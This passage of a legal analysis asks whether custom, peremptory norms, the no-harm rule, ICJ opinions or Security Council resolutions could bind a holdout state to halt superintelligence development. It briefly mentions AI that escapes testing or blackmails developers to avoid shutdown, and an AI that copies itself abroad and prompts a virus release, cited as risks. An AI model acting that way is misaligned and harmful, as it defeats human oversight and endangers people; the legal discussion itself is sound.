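The General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI in March 2024, without a vote. The International Law Commission treats such resolutions as possible evidence of what states believe the law is, depending on the wording, the level of support and the explanations that governments give. This one warns that misused or badly designed AI "could pose potential risks and challenges", and it asks states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. That is fairly close to a prohibition, but it concerns the use of AI and appeals to duties that states already have. The resolution does not cover military AI or mention superintelligence. Most of it encourages states to develop AI and share its benefits, so it is weak evidence of a legal duty to halt anything, and any state practice it shows is the promotion of AI.

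Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that governments, across documents from the UN, the OECD and other bodies, write about AI as a revolution that is bound to happen and that they must steer. It is hard to read such documents as showing that states believe the law forbids the technology. Natorski also describes states' commitments as soft law, and notes that only a few states take an active and continuous part in the most important initiatives. This makes it harder to show that state practice is representative, as a customary rule requires.

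States have argued more about the law on autonomous weapons. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/57, its third on weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe the parallel expert talks in Geneva, where most states endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" but disagreed about its legal status. Austria and Pakistan argued that the law of war already requires such control, while the United States called it useful guidance but not an existing legal requirement. Austria's position is evidence of *opinio juris*, and the American one is evidence against it. But both concern how soldiers use weapons, and a rule requiring human control of weapons would not stop a government from training a superintelligence in a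 civilian laboratory.

The declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain comes closer to the subject. The United States and China both endorsed its warning that the most capable general-purpose models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But states can believe something is dangerous without believing it is illegal, and the signatories did not say that international law obliged anyone to stop building them. Several signatories, including the United States and Britain, have since promoted building larger AI data centres. The Finnish and Norwegian statement of September 2026 goes further, but its signatories propose new rules and do not claim that existing law contains them.

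Military summits have had similar results. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024), from the Canadian think tank CIGI, counted at least seven international initiatives on military AI. It found little agreement that could guide governments, except that existing law applies.

Calls for "red lines" come closest to a ban on superintelligence, but they come mostly from people whose views do not create customary law. More than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, which asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. A year later the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful". A prohibition needs this kind of limit on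 what an AI system can do. Governments had still not agreed on binding limits by then, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

Under the Commission's conclusions, the conduct of private people does not count as practice, though it may prompt states to act. Türk, a UN official, was asking states to make a rule. In 1996 the judges were cautious about a similar request, the General Assembly's yearly call for a convention against using nuclear weapons. They took it as a sign of what many states wanted the law to become.

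Legislation would be better evidence, because it is something states do. The European Union bans certain AI practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. According to The Next Web's report, these bans all restrict how people use AI on other people. None limits how capable a system may be. The EU also adopted them as its own policy, without claiming that international law required every country to do the same.

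*The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026), from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, makes the most ambitious claim about custom. It argues that governments build both state practice and *opinio juris* when they repeat ideas such as "meaningful human control" in Security Council debates, General Assembly resolutions and reports by the Secretary-General.

This argument has some merit. Official statements can count as practice as well as belief, and lawyers may use one speech as evidence of both if they examine each separately. But a delegate can say that humans should control weapons without claiming that the law requires it, and the Secretary-General's reports record the views of UN staff. The American position in Geneva also shows that an important state can remain unpersuaded after others repeat a claim. The Center itself writes of a "gradual formation"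 of custom, and only about AI in conflict. Even if it is entirely right, the resulting rule would govern military operations and would not apply to State H's cluster.

Some evidence counts directly against a customary ban. American officials have told the Security Council that they reject centralised international control of AI. They were objecting to global governance in general, not claiming a specific right to build superintelligence, but a court would struggle to find general acceptance of a ban while the leading AI power held that position. Silence is also relevant, because the Commission accepts that a failure to protest can show that states regard conduct as lawful, if they knew about it and had reason to react. Several companies openly say that they are trying to build superintelligence, and no government appears to have accused another of breaking international law by letting them.

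### Custom in a hurry

If a customary ban took decades to form, a holdout would probably have caught up by then. But the International Court of Justice accepted in 1969 that custom can form in a short time if state practice is extensive and uniform enough. For example, President Truman claimed the resources of the American continental shelf in 1945. Other coastal states made similar claims, and by 1958 a coastal state's basic right to its shelf was already custom or close to it.

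The British-based jurist Bin Cheng went further in 1965. He argued that UN members could create "instant" custom by agreeing in a resolution that something was already law, with no need for earlier practice. He had in mind the General Assembly's resolutions on outer space, including a declaration of legal principles that it adopted unanimously in 1963. In 1987 the American scholar Frederic Kirgis proposed a sliding scale, on which a strong shared conviction could make up for scarce practice, especially where the conduct was very destructive. This theory is more attractive for a danger like superintelligence, because the first clear breach could kill everyone before states had built up a long record of violations and protests.

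The International Law Commission rejects both shortcuts. It found that states and courts had not adopted theories that rely on one element alone, and it says there is "no such thing as 'instant custom'". The space example is also less helpful than it looks. In the early years, only the Soviet Union and the United States were launching satellites, both supported the principles, and hardly anyone objected when satellites passed overhead. Even so, in 1967 they and many other states put the principles into a treaty.

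A custom against superintelligence could form quickly only if the United States, China and the other states with large computing clusters or advanced chip factories stopped developing it at roughly the same time. They would also have to declare that every state, including those outside the treaty, had the same legal duty, and pass domestic laws on that basis. When a company or government broke the ban, other states would have to protest that it had acted illegally, and no more than a few could defend it. All of this could happen within two or three years if governments were frightened enough. The custom would bind states that were undecided or silent, but State H could still claim an exemption because it had objected from the beginning.

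### A norm that no state may refuse

The exemption would disappear if the ban became a peremptory norm, also called *jus cogens*. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention defines this as a norm that "the international community of States as a whole" accepts as allowing no derogation, so states cannot depart from it by treaty. The International Law Commission confirmed in its 2022 conclusions on such norms that persistent objection does not exempt a state from them. Its illustrative list includes the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and torture.

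An advocate could argue that a ban on risking human extinction belongs on that list more obviously than anything already there. If no state may destroy one people, it seems absurd that a state may risk destroying all of them. This is a strong moral argument. Its legal weakness is that genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, which State H lacks. States can tell what a norm against torture or slavery forbids without a forecast, but the proposed norm would forbid taking a risk, so someone would have to decide how large a risk was too large and whose estimate to believe.

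Nuclear weapons are also an obstacle. States that rely on deterrence, including the United States and China, accept some chance of a war that could kill a large part of humanity. They would see that a general norm against taking such risks might apply to their own arsenals. A narrower norm about superintelligence would avoid this conflict, but it would need its own support and could rely less on the general horror of extinction.

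A peremptory ban would still have to meet the ordinary requirements. Most peremptory norms began as custom, and under the Commission's 2022 conclusions a very large and representative majority of states must also agree that the rule permits no exceptions. One government's refusal would not defeat the ban, but the supporting states would have to say in treaties, court pleadings and official statements that nobody could authorise superintelligence, and refuse exceptions to allies as well as rivals.

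A peremptory ban might be more than the coalition wants. The title of MIRI's paper refers to preventing the "premature" creation of superintelligence, which suggests that the parties might one day permit it. Under a peremptory ban, the United States and China could not do so by amending their treaty. They would have to wait until states generally had accepted a new norm of the same rank.

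## Do states already have a duty to prevent catastrophic harm from AI?

The coalition would not need a new custom if an existing one already covered State H's cluster. Under the no-harm rule in customary law, a state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states. The rule binds states whatever treaties they have joined. It is decades old, so State H's letter of objection would come too late. But State H can dispute whether the rule covers AI and how much it requires.

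### From a smelter to a pulp mill

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted into Washington State and damaged crops and timber. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. The tribunal let the smelter keep operating but required it to monitor its emissions and keep them within limits.

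The *Corfu Channel* case arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946 and more than forty sailors died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. In 1949 it held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised mills on the river between them. The judges described the duty to prevent harm as one of due diligence, meaning that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant damage but is not required to succeed. General international law also requires an environmental impact assessment before an industrial project that might significantly harm a shared resource. Uruguay had broken its duty to notify and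 negotiate before it authorised the mills. But Argentina failed to prove harmful pollution, and the one mill that had been built kept running.

### The climate opinion

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ what international law obliges states to do about greenhouse gases. The judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) relies on the climate treaties, the law of the sea, human rights law, and the customary duties to prevent significant harm to the environment and to cooperate in protecting it. The judges applied the duty of prevention to the climate system as a whole, rejecting some governments' argument that it covers only direct harm across a border.

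They called the required standard of care "stringent" because the risk to the climate is indisputably established and threatens every state. They explained that, in general, the standard rises with the probability and seriousness of harm.

The judges also said that states outside the climate treaties have the same customary duties as other states. If such a state cooperates with the treaty parties as fully as a party would, it may in some instances satisfy those duties. If it does not, it has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies comply with them. Markus Gehring, in *When Custom Binds All States* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), finds it difficult to see how a non-party could comply without at least cooperating closely with the climate regime.

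This is probably the most useful passage for the coalition. It suggests that an AI treaty's limits could influence what due diligence requires of State H, even though the treaty does not bind State H. But the climate treaties have nearly universal membership and add detail to a customary duty that the judges had already found to apply. A court would give less weight to an AI treaty with forty parties. The judges also said that the duty to cooperate does not require states to conclude treaties, so State H could offer talks and still refuse to join.

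The opinion is advisory, so it binds no one. The judges did not decide whether any particular state had broken the law, and they stressed that a court can only identify existing law, not anticipate new law. Other courts and many governments still treat such opinions as authoritative statements of the law.

### The case for a duty to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will drive humanity extinct. They accept that scientists disagree about whether this danger exists, but they say governments developed the precautionary principle for exactly this situation. The best-known version of the principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious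 or irreversible damage.

They then extend the precautionary principle beyond the environment. They point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and to World Trade Organization (WTO) rules that let governments provisionally restrict food imports when the evidence is incomplete. The Rio Declaration also puts human beings at the centre of its concerns. On this reasoning, a principle that protects people from pesticides should also protect them from an AI that might kill everyone.

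*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that precaution requires states to act and does not merely allow them to. Its main authority is a 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining by a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which said that a state sponsoring a mining company fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". Critics of AI regulation reply that it would give up definite benefits to avoid a speculative danger, and they often cite the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. But the paper points out that Sunstein accepts precaution against potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

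Druzin and colleagues turn last to the right to life, partly because human rights law has its own monitoring bodies and courts, while it may be hard to find a tribunal that can hear a general claim about precaution. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and regional treaties protect this right. Customary law does too, so State H is bound by it even if it joined none of those treaties. A state must not take life arbitrarily, and it must also protect people from other threats to their lives, including those from private companies and natural disasters.

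The UN's Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, says that this duty covers reasonably foreseeable threats, and that a state can violate it even if nobody dies. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must assess the dangers of AI, license and supervise its developers, and investigate and prosecute those responsible if a system kills people. They leave the details of regulation to others.

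### How binding is precaution?

Druzin and colleagues call precaution a general principle of international law, but they cite authority against this view in their own footnotes. A WTO panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. In the deep-sea mining opinion, the judges found only a trend towards making it part of customary international law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thought in 2007 that, in general international law, the principle applied only to the environment.

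The ICJ's climate opinion came after they wrote, and it supports them only in part. The court agreed that precaution is part of due diligence, so a state may not ignore a plausible risk just because the science is unsettled. But it described precaution as a guiding principle for interpreting and applying other rules. The coalition would therefore still need a rule that covers AI before precaution could make that rule stricter.

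A stronger version of the precautionary principle would require developers to prove that their systems are safe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* favours this for AI but concedes that the idea lacks sufficient international support. In *Pulp Mills* the ICJ refused to reverse the burden of proof on precautionary grounds. In 2025 it did place the burden of proof on uncooperative states outside the climate treaties, but only after finding that the danger of climate change was beyond dispute.

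The case law on the right to life gives the argument less support than it needs. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 decision about the Torres Strait Islands, in which the Human Rights Committee considered a threat from rising seas that was ten to fifteen years away. But the majority found that Australia had not violated the right to life, partly because it still had time to protect the islanders. The Committee has endorsed the precautionary approach, but in a passage about environmental damage and climate change. In cases about police protection of individuals, the European Court of Human Rights asks for a "real and immediate risk". Druzin and colleagues consider this test too narrow for dangers to a whole society.

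Courts also disagree about whether a state owes human rights duties to people abroad. The Inter-American Court accepted in 2017 that a state can be responsible for environmental damage to people outside its territory. In 2024 the European Court refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other governments over their emissions. The coalition could avoid this dispute, because a superintelligence that could kill everyone would also threaten State H's own population, and State H must protect their lives under either court's approach.

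### Harm that is not pollution

State H's lawyers would point out that the leading cases on due diligence concern fumes, rivers and the climate. The climate opinion describes a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, and loss of control over an AI system is not environmental harm in any normal sense. A catastrophe that killed everyone would presumably damage the environment too, but it would be strange for the legal argument to depend on that damage.

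The coalition could reply by citing *Corfu Channel*, where the harm was to ships and sailors, and the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm, which cover harm to persons and property as well as the environment. Those articles apply to lawful activities that risk causing harm through their physical consequences. They clearly cover a leaking chemical plant, but less clearly an AI that copies itself onto foreign computers and then persuades someone to release a virus. The deaths would be physical, but they would depend on steps outside State H that its engineers neither ordered nor foresaw.

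Governments already disagree about whether states have a similar legal duty to prevent hacking from their territory. In 2015 a UN group of experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts with information technology, but presented this as a voluntary norm. France and the Netherlands regard due diligence in cyberspace as a legal duty, while Israel has said that it does not see enough state practice to support one. Since governments disagree about whether the duty covers even hacking they know about, a court would hesitate to extend it to AI systems that have not been built yet.

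The coalition still has the better argument on principle, because the reason for the no-harm rule does not depend on the kind of harm. Usually only the state that controls a territory can lawfully prevent dangers arising there, and it makes little sense to require that state to prevent sulphur pollution but not something far more lethal. But no international court appears to have applied the rule to AI, so State H could fairly call this an extension of the law.

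### When experts disagree about the risk

Even if the rule covers AI, the coalition would have to show what due diligence requires. On climate change, the judges could rely on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which states accept as the best available science. No body on AI has comparable standing. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, and its reports might come to fill this role, but only if the panel's members can agree about superintelligence.

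State H could not settle the matter by saying it sincerely thinks the danger is overstated. According to the United Nations text of the climate opinion, whether a risk of significant harm exists "should be determined objectively". States must also actively seek the scientific information they need to judge a risk. If State H had commissioned no serious study of its cluster, its legal position would be weak even if the court doubted the danger.

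The case is harder if State H's scientists have published a careful assessment that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, while the coalition's experts put it at one in ten. Severity counts as well as probability, so a court could demand a great deal of care at odds well below one in ten. A one per cent chance of killing eight billion people, for example, means an expected 80 million deaths. But the law has no agreed formula for combining severity and probability, and judges would be reluctant to choose between two groups of qualified experts. They would find it easier to ask whether State H used a sound method, consulted its critics and took reasonable precautions.

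### Can a duty to regulate become a duty to stop?

Due diligence has usually led to safeguards rather than closure. Both the Trail smelter and the Uruguayan mill stayed open. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state that may suffer harm can demand consultations, but if they fail, the other state may still go ahead, although it must take its neighbours' interests into account.

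A duty to stop is easiest to defend if no safeguard could reduce a serious risk of extinction, because State H could then prevent the harm only by not running the cluster. Druzin and colleagues come close to this position, arguing that if designers cannot make AI comply with the right to life, states must consider whether their AI programmes are compatible with that right at all. State H would answer that its safeguards are adequate, and the coalition would have to prove otherwise.

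In June 1973, the ICJ came close to ordering France to halt its nuclear tests in the Pacific. Australia and New Zealand had sued over the tests, and the judges told France to avoid any that dropped fallout on either country's territory while the case continued. France carried on testing. The judges later dismissed the case because France had promised to stop, and they never decided whether the tests were lawful.

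On current evidence, a court that applied the no-harm rule to AI would be more likely to tell State H to assess the risk, notify and consult other governments, and supervise the cluster closely than to switch it off. General international law would give the court no basis for setting the legal limit on training at 10^24 FLOP. But if nearly every state had accepted that limit, the court might ask State H to show that its own precautions were as effective.

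Lawyers are having a similar debate about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying particles into the stratosphere. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, analyses competing interpretations of how the duty of prevention applies to it. The duty might count against spraying, which could disrupt rainfall in other countries, but it might also count in favour, since global warming is itself a harm that states must prevent. State H could similarly argue that its AI will prevent harm by curing diseases that kill millions.

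In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments not to carry out geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, except for small research studies, until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. The request is not binding, and the United States is not a party to the convention. Geoengineering acts directly on the atmosphere, so it fits the no-harm rule much better than AI does. If the rule does not clearly forbid geoengineering, it is unlikely to forbid running an AI data centre.

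### Who could bring a claim?

A state that breaks its climate obligations must end the breach, guarantee that it will not happen again and make full reparation to injured states, according to ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, a summary from a network of environmental lawyers. Other breaches of international law have the same consequences. With AI, though, the coalition would want to act before anyone was injured.

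It could then try to show that the duty is owed *erga omnes*, meaning to all states together. Any state may call for an end to a breach of such a duty, even without special injury. In 2025 the ICJ found that the duty to protect the climate system is owed *erga omnes*, as Gehring reports in Verfassungsblog. If the judges took the same view of AI, Samoa could object to State H's cluster as readily as the United States could. A proven breach might also allow countermeasures.

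The status has limits. In 2024 the ICJ told all states not to recognise or assist Israel's unlawful presence in the occupied Palestinian territory. It did not attach similar consequences to the climate duties, and one of its judges, Dire Tladi, criticised the court for not explaining the difference. The coalition therefore could not assume that a breach by State H would oblige every chip-exporting country to stop supplying it.

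Another problem is that a state may not breach a duty to prevent harm until the harm occurs. In 2007 the ICJ held that a state is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. If that rule applied to superintelligence, nobody would be left to bring a claim by the time a state was in breach. The coalition would do better to rely on the duty to assess risks, which a state can breach before any harm occurs. In 2015 the ICJ found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along a river without an environmental impact assessment, even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm.

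### Why State H must consent to a case

The ICJ cannot judge State H without its consent, even if the duty is owed to every state. All UN members are parties to the court's Statute, but this only makes the court available to them. A state must separately accept the court's jurisdiction, either for a particular dispute, through a treaty that refers disputes to the court, or by a general declaration. About 75 states have made such a declaration, and Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. States can exclude subjects from their declarations or withdraw the declarations entirely, as France did in January 1974 after the court's order about its nuclear tests.

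Portugal ran into this rule when it sued Australia for making an agreement with Indonesia about the seabed off East Timor, which Indonesia was occupying at the time. In 1995 the judges agreed that the duty to respect peoples' right to self-determination is owed to all states. But they could not rule against Australia without first judging the conduct of Indonesia, which had not accepted their jurisdiction. They explained that the importance of a duty and a state's consent to be judged are separate matters.

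The Gambia could sue Myanmar over the alleged genocide of the Rohingya because both had joined the Genocide Convention, which refers disputes to the ICJ. The no-harm rule is customary law and has no such clause. State H might also consent to the court's jurisdiction by accident. Albania gave the court jurisdiction over the *Corfu Channel* case in a letter replying to Britain's claim, so State H's lawyers would word any reply carefully.

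Human rights bodies, which Druzin and colleagues hoped would be easier to reach, also depend on states' consent. An individual can bring a complaint to the Human Rights Committee only against a state that has joined a separate protocol, and the Committee's findings are not binding judgments.

### Asking for an opinion on AI

The General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on AI without State H's agreement. Article 96 of the UN Charter lets the Assembly ask about any legal question, and no state can veto the request. In 1923 the ICJ's predecessor refused to advise on a dispute between Finland and Russia because Russia, which was outside the League of Nations, had not consented. The ICJ has since been much more willing to advise in such cases. In 2019 it gave an opinion on Britain's separation of the Chagos Islands from Mauritius, despite Britain's objections, because the Assembly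 wanted guidance on decolonisation.

The Assembly would therefore do best to ask what all states must do to prevent catastrophic harm from AI, without mentioning State H. A favourable answer would not bind State H, but it would make it harder for State H to claim that general international law does not cover its cluster. The answer would probably come late, since the climate opinion took almost 28 months. It could also be one that both sides can quote, as happened in 1996 with the Assembly's question about nuclear weapons. If the judges found that no existing duty covered loss of control over AI, State H would have a stronger defence than before.

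## Could the Security Council order every state to comply?

A decision of the UN Security Council would bind State H, unlike an advisory opinion, because State H agreed to carry out the Council's decisions when it joined the UN. The coalition would not need State H's further consent or a customary rule about AI. It would need a resolution that stays within the UN Charter and gets at least nine of the Council's fifteen votes, with no veto from any of the five permanent members.

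### How a resolution becomes binding

In Article 24 of the Charter, UN members give the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. In Article 25 they agree to "accept and carry out" its decisions. The Council's power to coerce comes mainly from Chapter VII. Under the chapter's first article, Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and then recommends or decides what to do.

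Article 40 lets the Council call for provisional measures, which keep a situation from getting worse without prejudging anyone's rights. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport or communications. Article 42 allows armed force if the Council considers that Article 41 measures would be inadequate or have failed. The Council might use Article 40 to demand that State H pause while experts assess the cluster. It could use Article 41 to order State H to stop and every other state to withhold chips from it.

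Whether a resolution binds states depends heavily on its wording. Ahlström explains in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* that members have pledged to carry out the Council's "decisions", so a paragraph in which the Council "decides" something creates a legal duty, while softer verbs usually only recommend. Governments still disagree about verbs in between, such as "demands". In March 2024 the Council demanded a ceasefire in Gaza for the month of Ramadan, and the United States called the resolution non-binding. Wang (2025) notes in *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council* that China, Slovenia and Sierra Leone were among the states that insisted it was binding. The ICJ said in 1971 that a resolution can bind even if it does not rely on Chapter VII, depending on its terms and the circumstances. The coalition would avoid this dispute by citing Chapter VII and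 writing "decides".

A binding decision also overrides other treaties, because Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over those under any other international agreement. The leading example is the dispute over the bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988. The United States and Britain wanted Libya to surrender two suspects. Libya argued that an aviation treaty, the Montreal Convention, let it try them at home, and it asked the ICJ to protect that right. On 31 March 1992, three days after the hearings ended, the Council ordered Libya to comply with the American and British requests. Two weeks later the ICJ turned Libya down, holding that, on a preliminary view, Article 25 obliged Libya to carry out the resolution and Article 103 put that duty above the Montreal Convention (quoted in Talmon 2005, *The Security Council as World Legislature*). If the Council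 imposed a chip embargo on State H, even a country that had promised State H open trade would have to follow it.

State H could not reply that its data centre is a domestic matter. Article 2(7) of the Charter keeps the UN out of matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction but makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

State H might consider leaving the UN instead. The Charter has no withdrawal clause, although the conference that founded the UN accepted that a member might leave in exceptional circumstances. Only Indonesia has tried, in January 1965, and it returned the following year. Leaving would do State H little good, because the Council could still order all the remaining members to impose sanctions on it.

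### How far a threat to the peace can stretch

The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", and lawyers accept that the Council has wide discretion to decide what counts. In 1977 it found that South Africa's acquisition of arms was a threat, in view of the policies and acts of the apartheid government. In January 1992 the Council's members declared that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was a threat, and added that instability could have economic, social, humanitarian and ecological sources. After the attacks of September 2001 the Council treated international terrorism in general as a threat, without tying it to a particular country.

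In September 2014 the Council determined that the extent of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa threatened international peace and security. Musmeci (2023), in *Taking Stock*, cites Ebola as evidence that the Council has steadily widened the concept of a threat to the peace beyond conflicts between states, and *From State Security to Human Security* includes environmental problems and grave human rights violations in the same trend. But the Council did not invoke Chapter VII in the Ebola resolution, and it mainly urged governments to send help and lift travel restrictions. Musmeci points out that the Council used a weaker phrase for COVID-19, calling the pandemic "likely to endanger" peace. So the Council has accepted that something other than violence can threaten the peace, but it has not used a disease as the basis for coercing a government.

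The coalition could argue that an uncontrolled superintelligence from State H's cluster would cross borders like a virus and kill far more people. Or it could argue that frightened rivals might attack the cluster and start a war. The risk of war fits the older meaning of a threat to the peace much better. But this argument is awkward for the coalition, because its members would be citing their own readiness to attack State H as a reason to restrain it.

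The NYU Center on International Cooperation concludes that AI's implications for findings under Article 39 "remain underdeveloped". The Council has debated AI repeatedly, and in September 2026 it held an informal discussion of how AI could help prevent and resolve conflicts, but it has no regular access to technical experts on the risks. The Center is mostly concerned with AI-enabled attacks that are hard to attribute. Attribution would be easier with State H, because it builds openly and everyone knows who owns the cluster. But the Council would lack an agreed assessment of how dangerous the cluster is.

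When the Security Council finds a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it makes a political judgement and need not prove the danger as a claimant would in court. When the Council debated a resolution on weapons proliferation in 2004, Pakistan objected that the threat was not imminent, and the Council adopted the resolution anyway. An unsupported finding about AI could be legally valid, but governments that doubted it would have less reason to carry out the orders that followed.

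### Orders to a single state

The Council has several times ordered individual states to give up weapons or the means of making them. In April 1991, after Iraq lost the war that followed its invasion of Kuwait, resolution 687 made the formal ceasefire conditional on Iraq accepting the Council's terms. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, agree not to acquire nuclear weapons, and admit international inspectors. Even then, Talmon observes, the Council only "invited" Iraq to ratify the treaty against biological weapons.

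In October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Council adopted resolution 1718. It ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes and to act strictly in accordance with the obligations of parties to the NPT. This turned the treaty's obligations into orders under the Charter. The Council could do the same with an AI treaty that State H never joined, by copying the treaty's 10^24 FLOP ceiling into a binding resolution. State H would then have to comply with the ceiling under the Charter, though it would still not be a party to the treaty.

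The facts of Iran's case are closer to State H's. Iran enriched uranium, which can fuel reactors or bombs, and insisted that it had a right to do so for peaceful purposes. In July 2006 the Council demanded under Article 40 that Iran suspend enrichment, including research and development. Iran refused, and in December the Council repeated the order under Article 41 and added sanctions in resolution 1737. The Council acted on the risk from a technology with both civilian and military uses, without expressly calling Iran's programme a threat to the peace or finding that Iran was building a bomb. State H's claim that its cluster is for medicine and chatbots would not legally prevent the Council from acting, just as Iran's claim about reactor fuel did not.

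Neither country did as it was told. Iran continued to enrich uranium, and North Korea has tested five more nuclear devices.

The Council handled India and Pakistan differently after their nuclear tests in May 1998. In resolution 1172 it demanded that they stop testing and called on them to end their weapons programmes. The preamble recalled that the spread of such weapons threatens international peace and security. But the Council did not invoke Chapter VII or impose sanctions, and both countries kept their weapons.

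India and Pakistan broke no treaty by acquiring nuclear weapons, so they resemble State H more than the other three do. Even Iran was an NPT party in trouble with nuclear inspectors. Article 39 doesn't require any prior wrongdoing, so the Council could lawfully treat State H as it treated Iran. But a government protecting State H would ask why a data centre deserved harsher measures than the Council took over India's and Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998.

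### Laws for every state

For most of its history the Council issued orders about particular crises. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it adopted resolution 1373, which required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. The resolution named no country and had no end date. Many of its terms came from a 1999 convention on terrorist financing that then had only four parties, according to Musmeci, so the Council made parts of a treaty binding on more than 180 states that had not joined it. Costa Rica's delegate said the Council had legislated for the rest of the world for the first time in history.

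Hardly anyone protested resolution 1373. According to Musmeci, this was because the American drafters allowed no open debate beforehand and few governments wanted to seem soft on terrorism that month. Some governments also found the resolution useful at home. *Anti-Terrorism Resolutions* recounts that when India's government brought a disputed anti-terrorism bill to parliament, its home minister argued that the resolution gave India a duty to the international community to pass it.

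Resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction, was harder to pass. The existing treaties mainly regulated states, and investigators had recently exposed the private network through which the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan sold nuclear technology. Amending the treaties would have taken years. In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the Council to act. American diplomats then negotiated a draft with the other permanent members for months before showing it to the ten elected members, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. Other governments complained, and the Council held an open debate on 22 April 2004, in which more than a third of the UN's members spoke. Ahlström reports that most speakers supported the aim, but most also had reservations about the Council making law for all states. Six days later, all fifteen Council members voted for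 the resolution.

Under resolution 1540, states must not support non-state actors who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws against such attempts, account for and protect dangerous materials, and control their borders and exports. The Council set up a committee to receive reports but provided no penalties for states that did not comply. It also stated that the resolution did not conflict with existing weapons treaties, and the American delegate assured governments that the resolution would not force them to join any treaty.

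India, which was not a member of the Council, objected in writing and in the debate. It worried about the Council's growing tendency to legislate for the international community, and it refused to accept obligations from treaties it had not signed or ratified, such as the NPT. Indonesia and Iran argued that the Charter gives the Council no authority to act as a world legislature. Nepal complained that the resolution was something like a treaty made by decree. Cuba feared that some power would treat the resolution as advance permission to use force. Pakistan questioned the Council's right to prescribe laws to national parliaments, but it was a Council member that year and voted in favour.

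Several other governments accepted the resolution as an exception. Switzerland said that such obligations should normally come from treaties and that the Council could create them only in exceptional circumstances, to meet an urgent need. Algeria and the Philippines said much the same. Singapore agreed that a treaty would be ideal but thought there was no time for one.

States were slow to comply. Only 59 of the UN's 191 members reported by the October 2004 deadline, and 62 had still not done so in April 2006. Of the 129 that had reported by then, 80 said they had some export controls on the relevant items. Most of the missing reports came from developing countries with little trade in such goods, so the gap was smaller than it appears from these figures. But when the Council sets a general standard, as it did here by requiring "appropriate" controls, each government largely decides what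 that means.

### Did the Council exceed its powers?

Matthew Happold argued in 2003 that the Council had exceeded its powers by imposing a general rule with no end date. On his reading, the Charter essentially limits the Council to reacting to specific situations and leaves the promotion of new international law to the General Assembly, where every member has a vote. Even the Assembly can only make recommendations. The appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had said in 1995 that the UN system contains no legislature in the technical sense. Musmeci agrees with the restrictive view and thinks Chapter VII allows only what a particular peace-enforcement action requires.

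The American lawyer Eric Rosand replied in 2004 that nothing in the Charter limits the Council to specific situations, even though earlier Councils had confined themselves to them. He argued that terrorists and weapons smugglers do not keep to one country or period, and that a Council that had to wait for each crisis could not provide the "prompt and effective action" that Article 24 calls for. Rosand accepted that resolutions 1373 and 1540 were a new kind of measure but considered them lawful. He also wanted safeguards to keep other governments willing to cooperate. Musmeci presses him on his concession that the case for legislating rests mainly on practical grounds.

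Talmon also thinks the Council must be able to deal with threats in the abstract. But the measures must have a genuine link to maintaining peace, and he stresses that Article 25 commits members to decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". The Council therefore can't regulate a subject just because regulation would be useful. Hinojosa Martínez likewise concludes that the Council has a legislative capacity.

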